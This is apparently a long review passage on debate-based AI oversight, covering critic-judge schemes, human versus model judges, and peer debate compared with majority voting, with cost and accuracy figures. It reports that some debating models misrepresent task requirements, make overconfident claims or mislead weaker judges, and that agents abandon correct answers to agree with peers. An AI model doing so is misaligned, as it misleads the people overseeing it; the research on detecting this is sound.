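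Where debate helped, the share of all verdicts that wrongly approved a solution fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while wrongful rejections barely changed. One programming problem asked for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's program rejected only totals below n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. With three nodes the minimum is 5, so the program wrongly accepted 3 and 4. Without a debate, Qwen3.5-35B traced the sample inputs and one easy case, then approved the program. After the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge worked through a test that neither debater had tried, then rejected the program.

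### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues found that two conditions separated the critic-judge pairings that gained from those that did not. The critic has to be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge that sees only the solution, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was slightly worse than the judge (the gpt-oss pairing) or only 0.7 points better (the smaller Qwen pairing). The critic was better at checking solutions than at writing them in all five pairings, so that alone was not enough to produce a gain.

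The team had Claude Opus read the judges' responses and record whether each judge did its own checking. In the three pairings that gained, judges checked in 78% to 100% of the correct verdicts reviewed, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge checked in 67% to 82% of them without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. No person has tested how reliable these labels are, but labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain a drop this large.

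In one gpt-oss debate, the proposer's program printed 4 for the input 0, where the right answer was 1. The critic cited that input but misstated what the program would print. The judge replied with a table of checks that wrongly listed a special case for 0 in the code, and it approved the program with 99% confidence.

Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in the other two, so the experiment cannot show how much each one matters alone. Elasky and colleagues call their account a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings. A further test supports the part about the critic's advantage. When they replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, which had also served as critic, the gain over consultancy shrank from 14.0 to 3.3 points. With the simpler prompt, it was 1.9 points and no longer significant. The gain shrank because the stronger judge could find more of the errors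 without debate, not because the debates had become worse.

### Answer, critique, judgement

The rebuttals added nothing measurable. In the three pairings that gained, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first response gave the same verdict as judges of the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. Kenton and colleagues had likewise found that one round was as good as three. A scheme with no training can therefore stop after three steps:

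1. A strong model answers the question.
2. In a separate call, a critic sees the question and the answer, says whether it agrees and gives its reasons.
3. A weaker judge reads the question, the answer and the critique, checks the critic's claims and gives a verdict.

For the larger Qwen pairing, the critique and judgement used about 30,600 tokens per problem and cost 2.1 cents, compared with 60,300 tokens and 5.9 cents for a full debate. Judging the answer with no critique cost 1.6 cents. These figures exclude the cost of the original answer, which is the same in each case. A second independent consultant arguing the other side did not provide the benefit of a critic. When Elasky and colleagues added one, the judge's score did not change significantly in the larger Qwen pairing and fell by 5.6 points in the smaller one.

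They recommend testing the sequence on a small set of questions with known answers before using it, to see whether the critic beats a judge working alone and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. They also suggest asking critics for objections the judge can test, such as an input on which the program fails, and letting critics agree when they find no fault. Critics wrongly rejected a correct solution in 3% to 11% of the programming problems but in less than 2% of the puzzles. A false account of how a program runs can look convincing to a judge who does not run it, whereas a false rule for a puzzle has to fit several worked examples.

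With the critic's help, the judges in the three successful pairings scored within 3 points of the critic's own score. A developer who trusted the critic could have used its verdict directly with little loss in score. The judge matters more when the critic might mislead, but nobody instructed these critics to mislead.

The results cover tasks where a program can check the answer. The team hopes that critics will also help with research plans or experimental designs, but did not test this. Even on code, a faulty answer key can distort the comparison. In the group's earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, debate appeared to make judges approve far more wrong solutions. The group traced this to faulty tests and unclear task descriptions, and a later automated review flagged problems in 57% of the tasks.

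### People and models judging the same kind of debate

Carro, Mester and colleagues compared human and model judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026). They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technical subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States held back an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one is that the country paid for exploratory research and then concluded that such flights were not viable.

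Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair for three rounds. In each round they wrote simultaneously, with at most 100 words per turn. The team swapped the order of the arguments to make a second version of every debate. Judges could see everything the debaters wrote and no source was hidden, but the human judges were not experts in the subjects.

The team analysed 507 decisions by people recruited online. Each participant chose a statement, read one debate or took part in one consultancy, and then chose again. Some answered a related question the second time, which tested whether what they had learned carried over. Others then discussed the debate in a group.

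| Condition | Right before | Right after reading | Right after discussion | Significant gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | – | No |
| Debate, same question | 41.3% | 57.6% | – | Yes |
| Debate, related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | – | No |
| Majority vote of three people | 43.1% | 62.5% | – | Yes |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – | Yes |
| Discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% | No |
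| Discussion between one person and two models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% | No |

Of the 92 people who answered the same question before and after a debate, 19 switched from the wrong statement to the right one and 4 switched from right to wrong. In consultancy, 16 of 80 people switched to the right statement and 18 switched to the wrong one. Consultancy still raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100.

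This is good evidence that debate corrected more mistakes than it caused, but the final accuracy of 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also started about ten percentage points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. After a debate, 53 of 92 people were right, compared with 39 of 80 after a consultancy, and chance could produce that difference in groups of this size.

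People who were more confident after a debate were more often right. Of the participants who answered the same question again, including those about to join a discussion with other people, 61.3% were right, compared with 74.0% of those who put their confidence at 75 or higher. A supervisor could use these confidence ratings to decide which verdicts need a second look.

The model judges mostly knew the facts already. The next table shows how they did without any instruction about what to believe.

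| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | 0.48 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Below 0.01 |

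The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if debate had no effect. Accuracy changed significantly after debate for only two models, with GPT-5.2 improving and Gemma-3-4B getting worse. Claude Sonnet 4 also lost accuracy after consultancy, with a significant drop from 84.4% to 76.6%.

When the team gave half the judges a true general belief and half a false one, debate significantly raised the overall accuracy of GPT-4o (from 53.8% to 60.9%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 50.3% to 60.1%). The overall accuracy of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 did not change significantly.

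For the small open models, the order of the arguments often mattered more than their content. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27.3% when it came second. For Llama, the figures were 83.3% and 42.4%. Averaging over both orders hides this difference, and testing only the favourable order would have made the debates look much more helpful. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant effect of order.

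### Juries

People gained most from debate when their verdicts were combined by voting. The researchers did not recruit separate juries for this, but formed 72 groups of three from participants who had read the same debate. The weighted vote was right in 47 groups and the plain vote in 45, too small a difference to show that weighting helps.

People who held a discussion for 3 to 10 minutes after the debate were no more accurate than before, although their confidence rose again. People who joined two models in a discussion improved slightly, but not significantly.

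The team instructed the judges on each model jury to hold opposing beliefs. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a majority vote was right 53.8% of the time and a weighted vote 55.3%, neither a significant gain from debate. Panels that had to discuss the question until they agreed did worse, and their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion. This drop came mainly from panels in which most judges held the true belief. Before the discussion, 92.6% of these panels had a correct majority, but only 81.9% reached the correct answer. Panels of seven were not significantly more accurate than panels of three.

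Conformity explains some of this. In panels of three copies that did not have to agree, judges in the minority changed their answers 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panels had to agree, minority judges changed their answers 53.8% of the time. The mixed panels of seven did gain from discussion, but their judges had different assigned personas as well as different underlying models, so the experiment cannot show which difference helped.

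### Why people and weaker models might differ

Carro and colleagues think debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The human judges knew little about the subjects, while the models had probably seen the facts in training. A model that is right 92% of the time before the debate has little room to improve. A model that errs because its prompt tells it to hold a false belief is also told to change its mind for good reasons, so it may be weighing the two instructions rather than the evidence.

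Their second suggestion is that debate works best when the gap in ability is neither very small nor very large. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters in ability, and the small open models too weak to assess the arguments. However, Claude Opus 4.5 gained 15.7 points in the puzzle experiment from debates between copies of its immediate successor. The critic's advantage on the particular task therefore seems to predict whether debate helps better than general ability does. People also do not fit on a single scale of ability, since someone can lack the facts about nuclear fusion and still notice that one debater has avoided the other's main point.

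The judge's training may also matter. Kenton and colleagues suspect that judging debates is unfamiliar to models tuned to answer questions directly, and they suggest training judges for the task. The gpt-oss judge checks less after a critic's turn, which would fit that explanation.

The human results also need careful interpretation. Judges in Khan and colleagues' study reached 88% accuracy, but they had passed a selection test, practised for weeks and could rely on checked quotations. Carro's participants read one debate each and had no quotation checker. Human accuracy evidently depends on the judges' preparation and the evidence available to them, as well as on whether the debater has an opponent.

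Automated judging would save people's time, but success with human judges is not evidence that a cheaper model will judge as well, and adding more copies of the same model did not fix its errors. A developer would need to test the chosen judge on the kind of question it will decide, presenting the arguments in both orders and comparing the results with those of the same judge working alone. Such a test requires known answers, which are hardest to obtain where people most need help with supervision.

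## Prompted peer debate compared with independent voting

Peer debate has no outside judge who could be misled, but majority voting is simpler. Both methods use computation to generate extra answers, so peer debate is worthwhile only if an answer written after reading the others improves the result more than another independent answer would.

### The procedure and its first results

Most later tests closely follow the procedure that Du and colleagues used on the chest-of-gems problem. The agents answer alone, then read one another's answers and revise for a fixed number of rounds. The most common final answer becomes the group's answer. In most of the work below, "three agents over three rounds" means each agent answers once and revises twice, so the model writes nine answers in all. Du and colleagues mainly used three agents and two rounds, with the ChatGPT model of the time.

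| Task | One agent | One agent revising its own answer | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0% | 72.1% | 69.0% | 81.8% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 77.0% | 75.0% | 81.0% | 85.0% |
| Facts in biographies | 66.0% | 68.3% | – | 73.8% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 63.9% | 57.7% | – | 71.1% |

Debate scored highest on every task. In some cases all the agents started with wrong answers but ended with the right one, which a vote on their first answers could not have achieved. However, these results were weak evidence that debate was better than voting. Du and colleagues reported no vote for the two factual tasks, and debate's 4-point lead in grade-school mathematics was about as large as the stated uncertainty in each figure. Debate also used more computation, because the voting agents had no revision rounds.

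Tian Liang and colleagues proposed a more adversarial version in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023). They noticed that a model asked to reflect on its own answer rarely produces new ideas once it is confident, even if the answer is wrong. Their agents therefore argue "tit for tat", while a judge manages the exchange, can end it early and gives the final solution. The scheme worked well only with early stopping and a modest level of opposition. They also found that the judge might not be fair when the agents were different models.

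### What three agents over three rounds cost

Suppose a question takes 100 tokens and every answer takes 300. In the first round, three agents read a total of 300 tokens and write 900. In the second round, each agent reads the question and all three answers, including its own, which comes to 1,000 tokens per agent and 3,000 in total. In the third round, each agent also reads the three revised answers, which brings the count to 1,900 tokens per agent and 5,700 in total. Over all three rounds, the agents read 9,000 tokens and write 2,700.

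Voting over nine independent samples also produces 2,700 tokens of output but requires only 900 tokens of input. Debate therefore requires ten times as much input and uses 3.25 times as many tokens overall. A script that passes on only the latest answers would reduce debate's total from 11,700 to 9,000 tokens, which is still 2.5 times as many as voting uses.

Measurements are close to this estimate. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared three agents debating for three rounds with nine independent samples across 23 open models. The two methods generated almost the same number of tokens, but debate used 3.4 times as many in total because of the rereading. It also took 1.6 times as long, since each round can't start until the previous one finishes.

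Adding agents widens the gap between tokens read and tokens written. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested teams of ten in which each agent read the reasoning of its nine peers, with each peer's reasoning cut to 140 tokens to save space. On hard arithmetic problems, a team of Qwen2.5-7B agents still read about 15,800 tokens per problem, compared with 3,100 when the same agents revised their answers alone. The team wrote about 2,400 tokens when agents read their peers and 2,300 when they revised alone.

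Long questions also raise costs, because every call must repeat the question. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, used questions with about 2,000 tokens of source text. For each question, their seven-call debate used about 14,000 input tokens and cost 0.32 cents, while a vote among three samples used about 6,000 and cost 0.13 cents.

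A long debate can also fill a model's context window, the limited number of tokens it can handle at once, which may leave no space for an answer. Ferreira and colleagues found that five of their models, all of which reason at length, returned empty final answers for this reason, and the scoring program counted these as wrong. When debate and voting used the same randomness settings, debate first appeared to trail voting by 1.8 percentage points. After the team repeated the affected runs with larger windows, the difference fell to 0.06 points. Any test that reports a failure of long debates should therefore also report how many answers were empty.

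### Who speaks when, and who reads whom

Peer debaters, like debaters with a judge, can write simultaneously or in turn. Suppose one agent answers 225, another answers 595, and each finds the other's argument convincing. If they revise simultaneously, they may swap answers and still disagree. If they take turns, the first switches to 595, the second sees that they now agree, and the discussion can stop. Taking turns can save a round, but it gives the first speaker more influence over the rest.

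It is unclear whether having agents speak simultaneously or in turn affects accuracy in peer debate. Ferreira and colleagues and Bertalanič and Fortuna used only simultaneous rounds, so they did not compare the two. In judged debate, Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between them. The order in which a prompt lists the peers' answers does seem to matter. Bertalanič and Fortuna tested only one order, with the most confident peer first, and agents tended to favour that peer's answer as well as follow the majority. Position and stated confidence may each explain part of this preference.

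Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested three levels of visibility with five agents on seven sets of questions. The table gives average accuracy after two rounds of debate.

| What the agents read | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Every other agent's answer | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Only some agents' answers | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Answers combined by a central agent | 65.5% | 60.9% |
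| Nothing (vote on the first answers) | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Nothing (one agent, no vote) | 72.1% | 62.0% |

Reading fewer peers' answers made little difference on average. Routing everything through one agent made results much worse, probably because a single mistake by that agent then affects the whole group. The plain vote had the highest average for both models, although it used only the first five answers and none of the revisions. The size of its lead depends partly on arithmetic, where it clearly beat every form of debate. On professional medicine questions, Qwen did slightly better with debate.

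Peers influence an agent even when it sees only a few of them. Bertalanič and Fortuna varied how many peers each Qwen2.5-7B agent could see. On hard arithmetic, agents adopted the previous round's most common answer 69.4% of the time when they saw two peers and 73.4% when they saw nine. On hard exam questions, the figures were 77.2% and 85.5%. Debate was never more accurate than having the agents revise their answers alone, however many peers they saw.

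### Why debate may leave the average belief unchanged

Choi and colleagues have a mathematical explanation for the strength of voting. In their model, an agent's belief is a set of positive weights, one for each possible answer. If a question has two possible answers and the agent assigns a weight of 3 to the right one and 2 to the wrong one, it answers correctly with probability 3/5. Formally, the agent draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with these weights, then draws its answer using those probabilities. The weights represent the agent's uncertainty, and the draws represent the randomness of a model's output.

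After each round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent that gave it, itself included. If three identical agents read one another's answers and c of those answers were right, each agent assigns the right answer a probability of (3 + c)/8.

| Right answers among the three | Probability | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 62.5% |
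| 3 | 21.6% | 75.0% |

A good first round raises every agent's belief and a bad one lowers it, but the average of the new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is still exactly 60%. More generally, suppose an agent has belief p and weights that add up to S. If it reads n answers from agents whose average belief is p̄, its expected new belief is (Sp + np̄)/(S + n), which equals p whenever p̄ equals p. Identical agents that all read one another meet this condition in every round, because they start with the same weights and add the same answers.

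Choi and colleagues prove that belief in the right answer is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. Further rounds of debate therefore do not improve it on average. The proof holds for any number of possible answers.

An exchange can even make the majority vote slightly less accurate. In the example, a majority of the three first answers is right 64.8% of the time. After one exchange, each agent still has a 60% chance of being right, but the agents are less independent because their new answers all depend on the same first-round answers. Averaged over the four rows of the table, a new vote is right 64.2% of the time.

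A real debate can break several of the model's assumptions:

- **Agents only count answers.** In the model, a sound proof and a lucky guess have the same effect. A real agent may recognise the better argument, which would raise expected belief in the right answer, or fall for a fluent mistake, which would lower it.
- **Every answer adds the same weight.** Real agents may follow a majority, or a confident peer, far more than one vote's worth.
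- **Agents start with the same belief.** If an agent with an 80% belief debates two agents with 50%, it can expect to lose accuracy while they gain it. Choi and colleagues extend the proof to mixed groups, but there a combined measure of the group's belief stays constant, not each member's own.
- **Reading does no harm in itself.** A long or confusing context may disrupt an agent's reasoning, whatever its peers concluded.

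Choi and colleagues found that the average accuracy of individual agents stayed nearly flat from round to round, as the theoretical model predicts. Qwen2.5-7B's results on arithmetic fit less well. A single agent was right 81% of the time and a vote on the first answers 99%, but a vote after three rounds of full debate was right only 67% of the time. Loss of independence should lower the vote's accuracy towards that of a single agent, not far below it, so something in the exchange was probably making the answers worse.

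If the model is broadly right, debate needs something that favours correct answers over wrong ones. To test this, Choi and colleagues froze each agent's answer as soon as it was correct. After five rounds, Qwen's accuracy on formal logic questions was 68.3%, compared with 50.0% in ordinary debate. This method requires an answer key, so they also tried freezing any answer that matched the previous round's majority. That raised Qwen's average from 73.3% to 76.3%, close to the 76.9% from voting without debate.

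### Tests with equal budgets

A fair comparison gives each method the same resources, but researchers disagree about which resources to count. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gave each method the same number of thinking tokens, the text a model uses to reason before its final answer. *Think More or Read More?* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) made reading and reasoning share one context window. The table compares five tests from 2026.

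| Test | Form of debate | Alternative | Held equal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferreira and colleagues | 3 agents, 3 rounds | Vote among 9 samples | Number of answers | 84.4% for debate, 84.8% for voting |
| Bertalanič and Fortuna | 10 agents, 3 rounds | 10 agents revising alone, then voting | Agents and rounds | Debate lower in all 6 comparisons |
| Hu and colleagues | 2 agents and a moderator | Vote among 3 samples | Limit of 960 generated tokens | Debate ahead in 2 of 4 comparisons |
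| Tran and Kiela | 2 agents and an aggregator | One agent | Limit on thinking tokens | 38.8% for debate, 41.8% for one agent, at 1,000 tokens |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Groups of various sizes | Vote among the same number of samples | Context window and group size | Voting significantly better in 57% of settings, debate in 0.5% |

In September, Ferreira and colleagues tested more models than any of the other studies, ranging from 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters. They used small models because stronger ones already correctly answer almost all questions like those in the test, which leaves little for debate to improve.

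| Task | One agent | Debate | Vote among nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Exam questions | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Commonsense questions | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate and voting differed significantly only on the commonsense questions. Debate clearly improved on a single agent in three tasks, but voting over nine separate answers helped at least as much. To check whether the tasks were too easy, the team also used GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Debate led voting by 4 points in a pilot with seven models, but only because a setting cut some models off after 4,096 tokens of reasoning, which hurt the independent samples most. With the limit corrected and all 23 models included, debate scored 54.3% and voting 54.9%.

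In their May study, Bertalanič and Fortuna asked whether debate helps because agents read their peers' answers or simply because they get a second and third attempt. In the comparison condition, each of ten agents received its own previous answer and the same request to revise, but not its peers' answers.

| Benchmark and model | One agent, first answer | Debate | Revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|
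| Hard arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| Hard arithmetic, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% |
| Hard arithmetic, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% |
| Hard exam questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% |
| Hard exam questions, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| Hard exam questions, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% |

The two differences for Llama could be due to chance. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as revising alone. However, an argument cut to 140 tokens may lose the step that would have convinced a peer, so debate might have done better with longer messages.

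In another condition, agents read reasoning about unrelated problems instead of their peers' work. Qwen scored 63.2% on hard arithmetic in this condition, significantly higher than its 58.8% in debate. Useful methods may have carried over from the unrelated problems, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that debate works because agents check one another's reasoning.

In their study, also from May, Hu and colleagues limited debate and voting to 960 generated tokens each. Voting used three samples of up to 320 tokens, while debate split the allowance among opening answers, rebuttals, closing statements and a moderator's verdict. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, Llama-3.1-8B scored 43.7% with debate and 40.3% with voting. Ministral-3-8B scored 47.0% with debate and 49.0% with voting. Despite the equal limit, Llama typically wrote 518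 tokens in a debate and 26 in a vote, so debate's small lead with that model may reflect the extra writing.

On grade-school mathematics, Llama scored 83.3% with voting but only 60.7% with debate. Ministral scored 74.7% with voting and 79.3% with debate, but 90.7% with a single answer generated without random sampling. Random sampling had evidently made Ministral's arithmetic worse, so debate looked good only in comparison with a vote among unusually poor samples.

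Tran and Kiela compared debate with a single agent reasoning without interruption, not with a vote. Debate was the most consistently strong of their five multi-agent designs. Averaged over four models and two sets of questions, it trailed the single agent by 3 points with a budget of 1,000 thinking tokens and by 0.6 points with 10,000. It led by 8 points with 100 tokens, but Tran and Kiela discount this result because such a small budget produces almost no reasoning. At 1,000 tokens, debate scored 38.8%, compared with 33.3% for a design in which a judge chose among independent answers. Because that design used a judge, the result does not show how debate compares with a majority vote.

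Tran and Kiela base their theoretical argument on the data processing inequality, I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M). Here Y is the right answer, C is everything in the context, M is the set of messages that agents write from it, and I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A message cannot contain more information about the answer than the text it came from, so an ideal reader of the full context does at least as well as a reader of the messages alone. The inequality does not rule out a benefit from debate, because real models are not ideal readers and debaters usually see the question as well as the messages. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the context with random tokens, a chain of agents working step by step outperformed the single agent, but they did not test debate under those conditions.

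Nguyen and colleagues explain when the tokens used to read other agents' messages matter. An agent has W − q − c − (n − 1)m tokens left for reasoning, where W is the size of the context window, q and c are the lengths of the question and fixed instructions, and m is the length of the message from each of the other n − 1 agents. Suppose the window holds 2,000 tokens, the question and instructions together take 200, and each message takes 300. An agent working alone has 1,800 tokens for reasoning, but an agent in a group of five has only 600.

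Their theory also shows how much reading peers' messages must help to make up for this. Suppose a model's accuracy has a ceiling of 80% with unlimited tokens, and the model reaches 98% of that ceiling with 1,800 tokens but only 80% of it with 600. Reading peers' messages would then have to raise the ceiling by more than 18 percentage points for debate to beat voting. Nguyen and colleagues measured how much a peer's message changed the ceiling and found both small increases and small decreases.

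The comparison covered 980 combinations of context window, group size, model and task. Debate trailed voting most in small windows, and for Qwen2.5-7B on grade-school mathematics the gap had almost disappeared by 6,000 tokens. In large windows, then, debate is about as accurate as voting but costs more because it uses more tokens. None of the five tests used the strongest models of late 2026, which may be better at judging one another's arguments.

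### Errors that debate corrects

Agents do correct one another. In Ferreira and colleagues' debates, 7.6% of the agents' answers changed from wrong to right and 4.0% from right to wrong, so individual accuracy rose by 3.6 points on average, whereas the martingale model predicts no average change. Groups of different models overturned 63.7% of the wrong majorities they started with, compared with 42.9% for groups of copies of the same model.

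The gain in individual agents' accuracy does not carry over to the comparison with voting, for two reasons. First, many corrections happen in groups where the majority is already right. If two agents are right and the third joins them, that agent has improved but the group's answer stays the same. Second, agents can improve by copying the majority without evaluating any argument. Three independent agents that are each right 60% of the time would all rise to 64.8% if they adopted the majority's answer, which is the same accuracy a vote would have given.

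Debate does change the result when it corrects a wrong majority, but a vote among nine fresh answers can also overturn a mistake made by the first three. Ferreira and colleagues tested this with 80 teams of three different models. Debate scored 88.4%, while a vote among nine answers from the same three models scored 89.4%, a small but significant difference. Mixing models helped in itself. In debate, some teams of weak and middling models beat their best member by more than 10 points on knowledge questions, but those teams gained even more from voting.

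Almost all of debate's benefit came from the first exchange. In ten mixed teams, voting on the first answers gave an average accuracy of 84.6%. Accuracy rose to 87.2% after one exchange and 87.4% after two, and more rounds added nothing. Peer debate can therefore usually stop after one revision.

### Conditions under which debate helps

Disagreement among independent samples is one sign that a debate may be worthwhile. Hu and colleagues grouped the MuSiQue questions given to Llama by the outcome of its three-sample vote, then counted how often debate corrected a wrong vote or overturned a correct one.

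| The three votes | Questions | Debate corrected the vote | Debate spoiled the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 127 | 17 | 18 |
| Two against one | 99 | 14 | 17 |
| All different | 74 | 16 | 2 |

When all three answers differed, there were few correct answers for debate to overturn, and it corrected about a fifth of the cases. The pattern was weaker for Ministral, where debate corrected 14 answers and overturned 9 correct ones. Holding a debate only in these cases raised accuracy over the best single method by 1.3 points for Llama and 1.7 for Ministral, but neither gain was significant.

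This rule misses many of the questions that debate could fix. For Llama, 17 of the 47 wrong votes that debate corrected had been unanimous, so nothing in the vote showed that they needed discussion. Debate and voting solve different questions, so a selector that always picked the right method for each question could have reached 57.7%, compared with 43.7% for the best fixed method. However, it is difficult to tell in advance which questions need a debate.

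*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case that debate can beat voting with the same amount of compute. In its experiments, two agents, usually different models, look for errors in other models' responses. They debate only if their first answers differ. The agents are instructed to supply missing evidence, accept each other's correct points and look for weaknesses in their own claims. A program checks their quotations, and a judge decides.

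Chen and colleagues scored the results by F2, which combines precision and recall but penalises missed errors more than false alarms. Over ten runs, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B scored 83.5% with the collaborative scheme. The same pair scored 82.1% using Du and colleagues' method, and GPT-4o-mini alone scored 81.0%. In a separate comparison at about 14,700 tokens per question, the collaborative scheme also beat votes among 14 samples from either model alone. A vote across both models levelled off at about 82%, even with 28 calls.

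F2 can overstate the quality of a system that flags errors too readily. If 65% of responses contained an error, a program that flagged every response would score 90%. In a single run, the pair beat the better single model by 4.1 points on F2 but only 1.4 points on F1, so part of the gain may come from flagging more responses. The scheme also needs well-matched models. GPT-4o-mini paired with the weaker Mistral-Small scored 79.4%, lower than GPT-4o-mini alone. The scheme gave no improvement on grade-school mathematics, where a single small model was already right about 90% of the time.

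Smaller exceptions appear in the other tests. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in Tran and Kiela's main comparison, debate scored 47.0% on MuSiQue at 5,000 thinking tokens and the single agent scored 41.9%. Instructing the single agent to consider several interpretations before answering raised its score to 45.5%, which removed most of the gap. Ferreira and colleagues found that debate beat voting by 2.8 points on exam questions when two agents in a team of five used the weakest model. That was one of many comparisons, and the advantage did not extend to the other tasks.

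### Why agents give up right answers

The main failure is conformity, in which an agent adopts the group's answer without finding a fault in its own. Du and colleagues noticed that their agents were "agreeable" and suspected that training on human feedback was the cause. Bertalanič and Fortuna offer the same explanation. In their debates, Qwen and Llama agents adopted the previous round's most common answer 58% to 86% of the time.

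Following the majority often helps an individual agent, so a high rate of doing so does not prove harm. Harm is evident when agreement rises but accuracy does not. On the hard exam questions, Qwen agents agreed with the most common answer 90.1% of the time after debating and 81.7% after revising alone, yet the debating teams were 6 points less accurate. A user who treated agreement as a sign of reliability would therefore put more trust in the debating teams' less accurate answers.

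Confident peers are a particular problem because a model's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is right. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that models were extremely overconfident in every condition, and that debate made their confidence even less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Listing the most confident peer first can therefore put a wrong answer in the most influential position.

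Conformity does more harm when debating models differ in ability. Chen and colleagues found that when a strong agent debated a weaker one using Du and colleagues' method, the strong agent often gave up a correct judgement to reach agreement. The pair then scored close to the average of its members instead of matching the stronger one. GPT-4o-mini scored 81.0% alone and 76.9% in such debates with Mistral-Small.

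The same pair did worse when forced to disagree. With assigned opposite sides and a judge, it scored 42.9%, because the debaters misrepresented the task's requirements and made overconfident claims. In a single run, Liang and colleagues' method scored 53.4% with this pair, while GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.2%.

Some agents abandon correct answers without conforming to their peers. On hard arithmetic, Ministral agents that read their peers' work abandoned a correct answer 70% of the time and corrected a wrong one only 10.7% of the time. Agreement within the team was 55.2% when the agents revised alone but 42.3% when they read each other's work, so they were not simply copying a majority. Bertalanič and Fortuna conclude that the added text disrupted their reasoning. On the exam questions, the same model abandoned only 14.8% of its correct answers, so this weakness depends on the task as well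 as the model.

The final vote can also discard a right answer. In Ministral's arithmetic debates, at least one of the ten agents had the right answer at the end in 53.0% of cases, but the team chose it in only 20.7%. A perfect method of choosing among the agents' final answers could have recovered the difference. The share of cases in which at least one agent is right is less informative for multiple-choice questions, because ten agents guessing at random among four options would include the right one 94% of the time.

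Asking an agent to doubt itself does not reliably identify the answers that need discussion. Hu and colleagues took the 127 questions on which Llama's three votes agreed, asked the model for one reason its answer might be wrong, and then asked it to keep or change the answer. The model changed its answer every time, including on the 66 questions it had answered correctly. The wording may have encouraged changes, and Hu and colleagues did not test a prompt asking for a reason the answer might be right.

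## Roles, decision rules and dissent in model committees

Committees add structure to peer debate by assigning roles and setting a rule for the joint decision. Designers hope that a member whose job is to object will resist the pressure to agree, and that a sound rule will keep the group from discarding a right answer at the end. Some committees also record who disagreed and why.

### Who sits on a committee

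The simplest committee is one model writing every member's part in a single call. Wang and colleagues tested their version, Solo Performance Prompting, with GPT-4 on three tasks. In the trivia task, the model wrote a story that had to include the answers to five or ten unrelated questions. In a version of the word game Codenames, it chose a hint word and then guessed the target words from that hint. In the logic puzzles, it had to work out from clues who lived in which house.

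| Method | Trivia, five questions | Trivia, ten questions | Codenames | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 74.6% | 77.0% | 75.4% | 57.7% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 67.1% | 68.5% | 72.7% | 65.8% |
| One round of self-criticism | 73.9% | 76.9% | 64.6% | 60.0% |
| Several personas | 79.9% | 84.7% | 79.0% | 68.3% |

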